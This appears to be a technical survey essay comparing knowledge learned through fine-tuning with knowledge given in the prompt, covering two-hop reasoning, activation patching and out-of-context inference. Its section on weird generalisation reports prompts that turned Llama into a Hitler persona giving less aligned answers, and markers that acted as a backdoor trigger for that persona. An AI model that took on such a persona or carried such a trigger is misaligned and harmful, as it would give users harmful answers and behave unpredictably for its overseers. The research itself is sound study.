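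The order in which the model stores the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. A transformer processes its layers in sequence, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that holds Hay's birthplace. If training placed facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order and accuracy should be around 50%, but it was far below that. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the first 12 layers of Llama on the marriages and only the next 12 on the birthplaces, and accuracy stayed at chance. In a third experiment, they added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing Hay internally while it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

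Three other conditions gave better results:

1. **Both facts in one training document.** Llama could now answer some of the two-hop questions directly. Adding a few sentences about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten brought it back to chance, although the loss stayed better than random.
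2. **Both facts in the prompt.** Llama, with no fine-tuning, could also answer some of the questions when the prompt contained the relevant triplet and ten others in random order.
3. **One fact from pretraining.** Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked about Scala's creator or release year. Across 17 such datasets, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

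The first condition may not show that the model can combine facts. If "Showing" comes after "Russ" in the same document, next-token training can link them directly, without going through Hay. The second condition does not exactly match the fine-tuning experiment, since the prompt held 11 triplets and the training data held 693.

The third condition is more relevant to whether knowledge in the weights behaves distinctively. No training text linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so Llama must have combined the two facts. Its score of 20% is better than it looks, because it could answer only about 65% of the direct questions about the real-world facts. Both facts were in the weights, as they were in the experiment that failed, so failure to combine facts can't be a general property of knowledge in weights. Something about a fine-tuned second fact seems to make it harder to use. Balesni and colleagues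 ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes and the paraphrases as explanations, but could not identify the cause.

Balesni and colleagues offer a hypothesis about the failure. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as input. To answer a two-hop question directly, the model has to use its internal output from the first fact as the input to the second, and the two may have different forms. Writing out "Hay" solves this problem because the model then reads it as an ordinary input token. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis does not explain why models do better when the second fact is a real-world one.

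### Moving a fact between layers

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied models' internals to find out why they fail to connect memorized facts. They took facts from a biomedical database, such as "IGFBP3 is expressed in embryo" and "mecasermin targets IGFBP3", and fine-tuned six models on 1,000 of them at a time. Only about 4% to 5% of these facts were already in the models before fine-tuning. The two-hop questions combined two facts, as in "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?"

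After training, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the single facts and answered 12.4% of the two-hop questions. Dai and colleagues call this difference the knowing–using gap. To investigate it, they used activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one place in a model to another to see what changes. For the question above, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vectors at the word "embryo" after some layer, say layer 27.
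2. Run it on the same question again, but at another layer, say layer 18, replace the vectors at "embryo" with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual and check the answer.

They repeated this patching for every pair of layers. The copied vectors contain only what the model has computed from the question, so if the answer becomes correct, the model must have had the information it needed. Patching raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%.

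That figure counts a question as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. Dai and colleagues choose the pair after seeing the result and can choose a different one for each question. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question gets 36 × 36 = 1,296 attempts. Some of these could succeed by luck, so Dai and colleagues also inserted vectors from an unrelated question for comparison. The table shows the results for the three Qwen models.

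| Model | Single facts | Two-hop, direct answer | Two-hop, written steps | Two-hop, unrelated vectors | Two-hop, own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Even unrelated vectors raise the scores by about seven percentage points, which shows how much a lucky choice can add. The comparison also favours the model's own vectors, because Dai and colleagues inserted the unrelated ones only into the layer they came from. The 3B model therefore had 36 chances with unrelated vectors and 1,296 with its own. A more convincing control comes from about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never learned to use them. In those runs, patching at the entity's name solved 64% of the questions, compared with 14% at a random position.

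The most useful patches moved vectors into the middle layers. Many of these vectors came from late layers, which fits the idea that the model computes the bridge entity too late to use it. Moving a late vector back also lets the layers in between process it again, so extra computation could explain some of the gain. It can't explain all of the gain, because other successful patches moved vectors forward from early layers to the middle, skipping some processing. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores the fact where the model can recall it but the middle layers, which do the reasoning, don't use it. Once the model can recall the fact, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact.

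They then turned this diagnosis into a training method that avoids choosing layers afterwards. During fine-tuning, an extra loss term pulls the entity's vectors at the model's halfway point towards its vectors at three-quarters depth. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% for the 1.5B model, but two Llama models gained only about two percentage points. Scores improved in all 12 pairs of runs, so the effect seems real, but it is much smaller than the patching results suggest.

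Dai and colleagues did not test the models with the facts in the prompt, so the gap they found is between recalling facts and using them, not between facts in a prompt and facts in training. Their models also scored low when they wrote out their steps, unlike Balesni's. Balesni's training data included worked examples of the intermediate step, and accuracy fell when Balesni and colleagues removed them. Dai and colleagues trained their models only on short answers and marked wrong any output that did not label its answer as requested.

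Neither the model's size nor the number of facts seems to explain the low scores on two-hop questions. Llama models with one to eight billion weights all scored between 8% and 18%, as did Qwen2.5-3B with anywhere from 100 to 10,000 facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also reports near-perfect recall of single facts but chance accuracy on questions with two or three hops, regardless of the model's size. It attributes the failure to pretraining rather than a lack of capacity.

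Two further studies support the idea that the form of the bridge entity matters. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts. A standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. They then built models that run through their layers twice and, between passes, convert the bridge entity back into the vector for an input token. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly, but only when trained to predict just the answers. When the models had to predict every token, as language models normally do, accuracy rose and then fell, although they still remembered both facts.

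In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studies ordinary pretrained models and gives an example in which a fine-tuned model correctly states a person's new nationality but still answers every two-hop question as if she had her old one. According to Shi, this happens because fine-tuning changes the layers near the output, while the second hop reads from the middle layers. A training method that writes the fact where the second hop can read it reportedly solves the problem on Balesni's benchmark and lets Qwen and Llama models combine newly learned facts more often than facts they already knew. If other researchers confirm this, the failure to combine facts comes from the way ordinary fine-tuning writes them into the weights, and a model that keeps all its knowledge in the weights could avoid it.

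### Learning a pattern instead of a fact

Models may draw more conclusions from facts in the prompt in these comparisons because they generalise better from prompts, whatever the material. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with strings of symbols that contain no facts, generated by artificial grammars they wrote. They gave a model up to 1,024 strings from one grammar and checked whether it could tell new valid strings from strings with one error. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

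On this task, fine-tuning usually worked better than prompting. All 18 models, with up to 13 billion weights, scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. A few models did almost as well with the prompt as with fine-tuning, but for most the difference grew as the number of strings increased. Repeating the strings, which fine-tuning relies on, made the prompt less effective.

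Ghosh and colleagues then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new versions. Fine-tuning no longer had an advantage. Both methods did well on the grammar closest to the original and poorly on the rest.

So prompts don't have a general advantage. A model learns a grammar by picking up regularities from many examples, none of which is essential. To answer a two-hop question, it has to find two particular facts and connect them, which attention can do directly when both are in the prompt. Lampinen's team also tested a skill that falls between these two, an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting worked better with only a few examples, but as the number of examples grew, fine-tuning improved steadily and prompting did not.

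Ghosh and colleagues found that replacing the symbols of a grammar affected learning from the prompt more than it affected fine-tuning, and that tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining gave the worst results. Scores in Lampinen's study also dropped when the celebrities had nonsense names. Invented words therefore seem to hurt learning from the prompt more than fine-tuning, so experiments that use them may underestimate the prompt's advantage for ordinary facts.

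### Results from newer models

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tests more recent models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with their reasoning mode switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 other chains of facts, all three models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When they had to use facts from training instead, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of questions with two hops and at most 12% of those with four or more, although they had learned every fact involved.

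The facts in the prompt were invented and the remembered ones were real, so this comparison is not data-matched. It does show that the gap in two-hop questions persists in much larger models, and for facts from pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Models also struggle with longer chains of facts in the prompt. At six hops, Kimi's accuracy with invented facts was 29%, and the other two models were guessing. When the prompt gave real facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, accuracy at six hops was between 36% and 71%. It would be hard to attribute those answers to the prompt or to memory alone.

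We can use the two-hop figures to estimate how well a single answer indicates whether the model used facts from the prompt or from memory. Suppose half of the questions rely on each. At these accuracies, a wrong answer would come from memory at least 86% of the time, while a correct answer would come from the prompt only 59% to 73% of the time. A wrong answer is therefore much better evidence of the source than a correct one, but only if we already know that the model has both facts.

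Models also have to learn from training how to combine facts in a prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with eight billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of these other people, which guessing would get right 33% of the time. Standard transformers reached about 50%, and most of their small advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. The high scores of DeepSeek and Kimi therefore depend on what they learned earlier, as does the ability to reverse a fact in the prompt.

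A chain of thought should help with facts from training, because only one hop is left once the model has written down the bridge entity. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train fine-tuned models to reason this way. The models' scores on the hierarchy improved, especially on multi-hop questions, and the improvement carried over to new knowledge structures.

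On Berglund's celebrities, the same training helped less, and putting the facts in the prompt still worked best. The model learned to go from names to descriptions, so it can check a name once it has produced one. But written reasoning can only use what the model recalls, and the model does not reliably recall the right name from the description alone.

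## What can a model infer from training data that it misses in the prompt?

Fine-tuning usually worked better than prompting on artificial grammars, which contain no facts. Like the rules of a grammar, a fact can be spread over many examples. A thousand documents may each contain a small clue, and a model can find the answer only by combining the clues. Fine-tuning has sometimes worked better on such problems too, although the comparisons were far from equal.

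Berglund, Stickland and colleagues introduced out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context* (2023). According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), they fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, such as that Pangolin speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that they also found that models learn more from sources that the rest of the training data supports than from sources it contradicts.

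The Pangolin texts stated the fact outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can infer a fact that none of its training documents state, which they call inductive out-of-context reasoning. In their definition, a hidden fact, z, determines a set of training documents, D. After training on D, the model has to answer questions that look unlike anything in D and that it can answer well only if it has learned z.

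### Finding Paris from distances

In Treutlein and colleagues' best-known experiment, z is the identity of a city. They gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about it, such as that it lies 11,800 km from Santiago. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each with its own number. They compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that a close neighbour could not reveal the answer. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and included some compass directions. They trained the model on the 25,225 documents once.

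A single distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Santiago. A second distance leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules out one of them. The random errors turn the circles into broad bands, so three distances identify only a region. A few hundred are enough to locate a city to within tens of kilometres.

The fine-tuned models estimated distances to known cities that were not in the training data, with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city the code stood for, they named it correctly 56% of the time. They also gave the right local dish a probability of 57% when the four alternatives came from neighbouring countries, compared with 20% for guessing. No training document mentioned food, so the models must have connected the code name to facts about France learned before fine-tuning.

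Training may produce this result because the model already knows roughly where Paris is. Learning thousands of distances one by one would take many separate changes to the weights, whereas a change that makes the model treat "City 50337" like Paris lowers the loss on all of them at once. This would also explain why Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuned models mistook Ankara for Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Because of this bias, the researchers used only famous cities, and the models would probably do worse on an ordinary town. The models also had a hint, since every document and question came with an instruction stating that the numbers stood for real cities.

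### Five kinds of hidden fact

The other four tasks replace the city with coins, functions or variables.

| Task | Training documents | Hidden fact | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a coded city and known cities | Which city it is | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of four coins | The bias of each coin | Could often tell which way a coin was biased, but not whether it was biased at all |
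| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | The formula of each function | Wrote correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two of five functions they are | Beat the baseline, but with low accuracy |
| Parity Learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each variable | Gave the right value a probability of 80% |

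A model might write "x + 14" for any function it is asked about, and sometimes be right. To correct for this, Treutlein and colleagues usually used as a baseline how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different function.

The coin task shows how many documents a model can combine. Each document reports one flip, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from a bias of 0.8 with 90% confidence. When asked to choose between these values, the models preferred 0.8 whichever coin they had trained on. But those trained on the 0.8 coin gave 0.8 a higher probability, and this difference was enough to identify which coin 22 of the 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

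The models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, although they were trained only in the forward direction. This seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned the formula x + 14 can invert it using arithmetic it learned in pretraining. A model has no similar rule for getting from a description of an invented celebrity to the name.

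### The same documents in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put training documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned and asked it the same questions. The fine-tuned models did better on each of the five tasks, averaged over the questions in that task. With the documents in its prompt, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on the two function tasks and essentially failed on the other three.

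The prompt contained at most 200 documents, whereas the fine-tuned models had trained on up to 32,000 that were relevant to a question. Treutlein and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the gap, because going from 10 documents to 200 in the prompt hardly raised the scores. They are probably right about Locations, since 200 distances are more than enough to identify a city, and about the function x + 14, which can be identified from a few inputs and outputs. The limit matters more for Coins, because 200 flips are not many more than the 122 needed.

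The lack of a chain of thought seems a more serious handicap. GPT-3.5 had to combine 200 distances without writing anything down, which most people could not do either. Fine-tuning did its computation beforehand: one pass through the Locations data, with 32 documents per update, changed the weights almost 800 times. The experiment therefore compares a long calculation during training with a very short one when the model answers.

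Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate inductive out-of-context reasoning and did not try to improve the prompts. They say they don't expect fine-tuning to outperform prompting in general. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 made better use of the documents in its prompt than GPT-3.5 on every task. GPT-4o also improved on GPT-3.5 in Locations, but still fell short of what fine-tuning could achieve.

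GPT-3.5's failure when the distances are in the prompt helps show when the inference took place. If the model can't work out the city from distances it can read, it is unlikely to do so by silently recalling the same distances from its weights. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned the hidden facts during training. By the definitions given earlier, "Paris" is then a memorised answer, but it is also an inferred one, because no document states it. This is a problem for any scheme that treats retrieved, memorised and inferred answers as mutually exclusive.

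### Hidden structure in longer prompts

Current models can take much longer prompts and often write a long chain of thought, so GPT-3.5's failure is weak evidence about them. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned ordinary words to positions on a grid or a line and put a long random walk from word to word in the prompt. A model could work out the layout from the walk, much as it could a city's position from distances. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word.

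The researchers first tested open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models picked up the layout, since their internal vectors for neighbouring words moved closer together as the walk went on. But they reached only about 40% accuracy when they had to use it on a four-by-four grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Dai and colleagues found a similar failure to use fine-tuned facts, so a model can evidently hold information it fails to use, whether that information came from the prompt or from training.

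GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, so they too had trouble inferring it. Written reasoning did not reliably help, since removing it made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made the smaller Flash model much better.

These results suggest that leading models in 2025 still struggled to find a hidden structure in a prompt. They don't show that training would have worked better, because Lepori and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on the walks. Both model families are also more than a year old.

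### Paths through a memorised graph

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied a task on which models did much better when the facts were stored in their weights than when they were given in the prompt. The task uses a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which many separate paths run outwards from a central point. The model is shown the far end of one path and has to give the whole path, starting from the centre. The first step is the difficult one, because to choose the right branch the model has to trace the path back from its far end, which may be ten links away.

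In the original version of the task, every prompt contains a new graph as a list of links. Transformers trained on next-token prediction fail at this even on tiny graphs, because they guess the first step and then follow that branch. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained small transformers from scratch on the links of one fixed graph, and to give the first step for 75% of the paths. The graphs had up to 50,000 points, and in some of them the models reached 100% accuracy on the other paths, where they had seen only separate links.

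Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the models had learned vectors Φ that place points on the same path close together. In the simplest form, the score for point v after point u is Φ(u)·Φ(v), which can be high even for two points that never appeared together in training. The model can then choose the branch whose first point lies closest to the far end, without tracing the path. Similar arrangements appeared even when the models trained only on separate links. The models' ability to find the first step is surprising if the weights work like a lookup table. In that case, the score is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the vectors Φ are arbitrary labels and W records which points have a link, so the model has to look up one link after another to find the first step.

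The model with the graph in its weights has an advantage partly because of the experiment's design. It has to learn only one graph and has many updates in which to arrange the points, while the model with the graph in its prompt has to learn a method that works for any new graph. To handle large graphs, the model with the graph in its weights also had to be trained on links in both directions, which is another example of the reversal curse. The experiment shows that training can organise separate facts into something like a map, but it does not compare the two models on matched data.

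### True and false associations

In these tasks, the pattern in the training data was real. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether models also extend patterns that reflect no real connection. They fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. In one dataset, each of five cities had its own language, so everyone who lived in Paris spoke French. The training data gave both the city and the language for 20% of the people, and only the city for the rest. The researchers then asked the models which languages the rest spoke. Other datasets had the same structure but connected facts arbitrarily, such as a person's country and favourite programming language.

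The table shows the average rank of the expected answer among all the candidates, where 0 means the model always put it first. A model that narrowed the answer to five languages and guessed among them at random would average 2.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
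| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models almost always inferred the real language. They were less consistent on arbitrary connections, but 17 of the 20 scores were still better than 2. Huang and colleagues call the inferences about real languages generalisation and those about arbitrary connections hallucination, and argue that both come from one mechanism, which associates concepts that occur with the same people. The two differ in whether the connection holds outside the training data. Within the data, every person with a complete record fits the pattern, so a reader who knew nothing else might also expect the next person to fit it.

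Huang and colleagues' formal result explains how such a mechanism can arise in a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. The layer multiplies its input by two tables of weights in turn to get a score for each answer. One merged table could compute exactly the same scores, but they proved that training it leads to a different solution. Training favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) when the table is merged, and a small nuclear norm when there are two tables. The nuclear norm is the measure also used to explain why identity sentences can help with reversal.

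A simplified example is a table with rows for Ann and Raul and columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". The training data puts a 1 in every cell except Raul's cell for French, which is missing and can take any value x. The table's Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x is 0, so a model that minimizes it infers nothing about whether Raul speaks French. The nuclear norm falls from about 2.24 when x is 0 to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so a model that minimizes it infers that Raul speaks French. The arithmetic would be the same if the second column were "codes in Java".

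The theorem also gives the strength of the inference. The margin of an answer is the amount by which its score exceeds the score of any wrong answer, and on a scale where trained facts have a margin of at least 1, an inferred fact has a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people in each group with both facts in the training data and m_test is the number with only one. If one person in five has a complete record, as in the experiments above, the ratio is 1/4 and the margin is at least 0.5. Only the ratio matters, which fits the finding that four complete records per group can be enough. With a merged table, the correct implication has no advantage over the other implications.

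Real transformers keep the two tables separate, although the guarantee covers only one layer with fixed attention. The result is also a reason to be cautious about theories that merge the tables for convenience, including Zhu, Huang and colleagues' analysis of the reversal curse. Huang and colleagues don't report a matching test with the facts in the prompt, so a model might make the same unfounded associations when the facts are given that way.

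### Changes in a model's whole manner

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts can also change how a model behaves in general. For example, a model trained to give 19th-century bird names behaves in other ways as if it lived in the 19th century, according to a summary of earlier work in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). Researchers call this weird generalisation. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether a prompt could have the same effect.

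Researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birth in Austria near the German border. No single fact identified him. With about six facts in the prompt, the model claimed to be Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name, birth and parents. With 15, it did so almost every time. Its answers to five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, also became less aligned, meaning roughly less acceptable and more harmful. Their average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers.

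Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden change by treating each fact as evidence for a persona. They add the effects of fine-tuning and of the prompt to the model's initial inclination:

log odds of the persona = initial log odds + change from fine-tuning + change from the prompt.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 729 and each fact triples them. After three facts they are 1 to 27, after six they are even, and after ten they are 81 to 1. Evidence that builds up steadily can therefore look like a sudden change of character.

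A prompt can also tie the persona to a trigger. When Berczi and colleagues put special markers around the facts about Hitler and mixed in unmarked answers from an ordinary AI assistant, Llama took on the persona mainly when the new question also had the markers. Researchers had previously produced such triggers by fine-tuning.

Prompting and fine-tuning can also work against each other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts, then put answers from an ordinary assistant in its prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes of training, but only 14% after five. This suggests that the effect of training gets stronger the more often the model sees the facts.

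Prompting did not reproduce every effect of fine-tuning. Putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names in the prompt caused essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out a persona only if it is coherent and common in the pretraining data. This may be right, but fine-tuning also repeats its examples and updates the weights many times, and they did not test longer prompts.

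A larger study found that changes from prompting and fine-tuning spread differently. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models, each on short reactions to everyday events written from the viewpoint of someone with one belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. The models then answered a questionnaire that also covered other matters, such as how a person copes and explains events. They chose replies that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Models trained on the belief of being incapable were also three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions as models trained on the opposite belief, even when they could answer correctly.

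When Wu and colleagues described the belief in the prompt, it also had an effect, but this fell from 0.28 to 0.02 on their measure once they accounted for how closely each reply resembled the description. After the same correction for similarity to the training text, the effect of training was still 0.51. This suggests that training changed something more general than a preference for similar wording. However, the prompt described a persona, while the training data consisted of hundreds of reactions. Putting those reactions in the prompt might have had a broader effect than the description did.

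### Has anyone shown a crossover?

A crossover would mean that a model answers one kind of question better when documents are in its prompt and another kind better after training on the same documents. This would be stronger evidence for two kinds of knowledge than if the model always did better with one method, which could happen because the other method is weaker overall.

None of these experiments shows a crossover, where the prompt does better on one task and training does better on another. The prompt did better when Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini on reversals, and training did better when Treutlein and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on hidden facts, but the models, documents and number of examples also differed. When Berczi and colleagues tested Hitler's biography and bird names, the prompt matched fine-tuning in one case and failed in the other, so this isn't a crossover either.

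A proper test could use the distances to City 50337. A researcher could give a current model the same few thousand distances, either in its prompt or in training, and allow a chain of thought in both cases or in neither. The researcher could then ask which coded city lies 11,800 km from Santiago, which requires finding a single document and reversing it, and what the city's real name is, which requires combining many documents. If the model did better with the prompt on the first question and with training on the second, that would be a crossover. If a chain of thought made the model do better with the prompt on both, the advantage that training showed in 2024 would look like a result of how little computation GPT-3.5 could do before it answered.

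## Does the wording used in training limit how a fact can be recalled?

A model can fail to recall a fact it was trained on when the prompt is worded differently from the training text. After training on "The capital of Drevonia is Kalmet", it may complete "The capital of Drevonia is" correctly but fail on the list-style prompt "- Capital of Drevonia:". This is not the reversal curse, because the country still comes before the answer, and the prompt doesn't require a second fact.

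Training on the sentence helps more after the colon when the model's internal states after "is" and after the colon are more similar. In a simplified model, the score of "Kalmet" is w·h, where h is the vector at the last position of the prompt and w is a list of weights. Each training step on the sentence adds a small multiple of the vector after "is" to w. The score after the colon therefore rises only to the extent that the vector there points in the same direction as the vector after "is".

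Suppose "Kalmet" starts with a one in a million chance of coming next, both after "is" and after the colon, and training raises its score after "is" by 16, which brings its probability there to 90%. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9 (where 1 means the same direction), its score after the colon rises by 14.4 and its probability there becomes 64%. If the similarity is 0.2, the score rises by 3.2 and the probability is about one in 41,000.

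A failure after the colon could therefore mean that the model learned the fact weakly, or that it learned the fact well but can't recall it from that wording. Ordinary fine-tuning can't show which, because the model learns the fact and the wording together.

### Two models, the same new facts

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these kinds of learning by training two copies of Pythia-410M (about 410 million weights) in two stages. First, one copy was trained on 1,000 invented capitals written only as statements, and the other on the same capitals in five forms, including questions, short dialogues and entries such as "Capital of A: B". Both copies were then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. Each new fact appeared about eleven times, scattered among unrelated sentences.

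The table shows how often each copy then produced the right capital for 300 of the new facts, averaged over eight runs.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
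| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Jang and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two copies in the probability of the right answer in the trained wording, so both seem to have learned the new facts equally well. The first copy still scored zero on the list form after training four times as long on those facts. The difference must therefore come from the first stage, before either copy had seen the facts.

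Despite the 97.7%, the second copy had learned to recall facts from only a few more wordings. The list form appeared in neither stage, but it differs from "Capital of A: B" only by the hyphen in front. The second copy still failed on most prompts that used "X's capital is" or "X capital:", which share no two adjacent tokens with any form from the first stage.

In the first stage, the form mattered more than the answers. When Jang and colleagues paired every country with another country's capital, the model later scored 63.9% on the list form for the new, correct capitals. When they used currencies instead of capitals, it scored 90.0%. These training sets differed in size from the original, so the exact differences between the scores mean little, but both are far above zero.

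A model can also learn a form while it learns the facts. When Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms and the rest as statements, accuracy on the list form rose to 38.1% for facts the model had seen only as statements. When they wrote 20% of the facts in the five forms, it rose to 74.4%.

### The words just before the answer

Most requests the first copy could answer end much like the training sentence. Changing the colon in "- Capital of X:" to "is" raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 94.8%. Across 16 requests, average accuracy was 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four did. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request made almost no difference.

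The prompt's meaning also affects recall. "The capital city of X is" and "The seat of government of X is" match the end of the training sentence equally closely, but the first copy scored 88.5% with "capital city" and 35.9% with "seat of government".

Jang and colleagues then used activation patching on the model's internal state just before the answer. When they replaced the vector from "- Capital of X:" with the one from "The capital of X is" a few layers into the model, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a random vector of the same size did not restore accuracy, and neither did swapping vectors at the country's name.

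A vector copied from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one from a request about a currency (94.6%), so the copied vector was not supplying the answer. Much of the effect comes from the last word. In the lowest layer, the swap amounts to replacing the colon with "is". Four layers up, even a vector from "The weather today is" raised accuracy to 73.4%. Two layers above that, the weather vector had almost no effect, while vectors from requests about other facts still restored at least 70%, so the state there must contain something more specific than the word "is".

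The model's internal state during training also affects recall. While the model trained on the new statements, Jang and colleagues shifted the vector before each answer towards the vectors that other request forms produce. They removed the shift before testing, and accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. In the simplified model above, too, strengthening the answer for a vector like the one after a colon makes the answer available after a colon.

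The models were all small, with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights, and they failed to different degrees. Without any first-stage practice in other forms, Pythia-1.4B scored 4.0% on the list form and Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.8%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3%. Qwen's pretraining data may have included more lists of this kind. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models also trained on many kinds of instructions may show a much smaller gap, or none.

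### Paraphrases in the training text

The usual remedy for narrow recall is to train on several phrasings of each fact. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, treat every position in a document as a labelled example. The text "Elon Musk was raised in" is an input with the label "South", and the question "Where did Elon Musk grow up?" has the same label if the answer is "South Africa". Training on the document can then carry over to the question, as it would between two examples of the same task. Paraphrases should help because they give the model more examples to generalise from than a single document does.

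Qwen 2 1.5B answered questions about 1,000 invented biographies more accurately as it learned the documents. Its accuracy rose much higher when it trained on three versions of each biography than when it trained on one.

Paraphrases don't help with every request, though. Jang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the new facts as other statements ending in "is", instead of using the five forms. Accuracy was only 0.3% on the list form, where the request ends in a colon.

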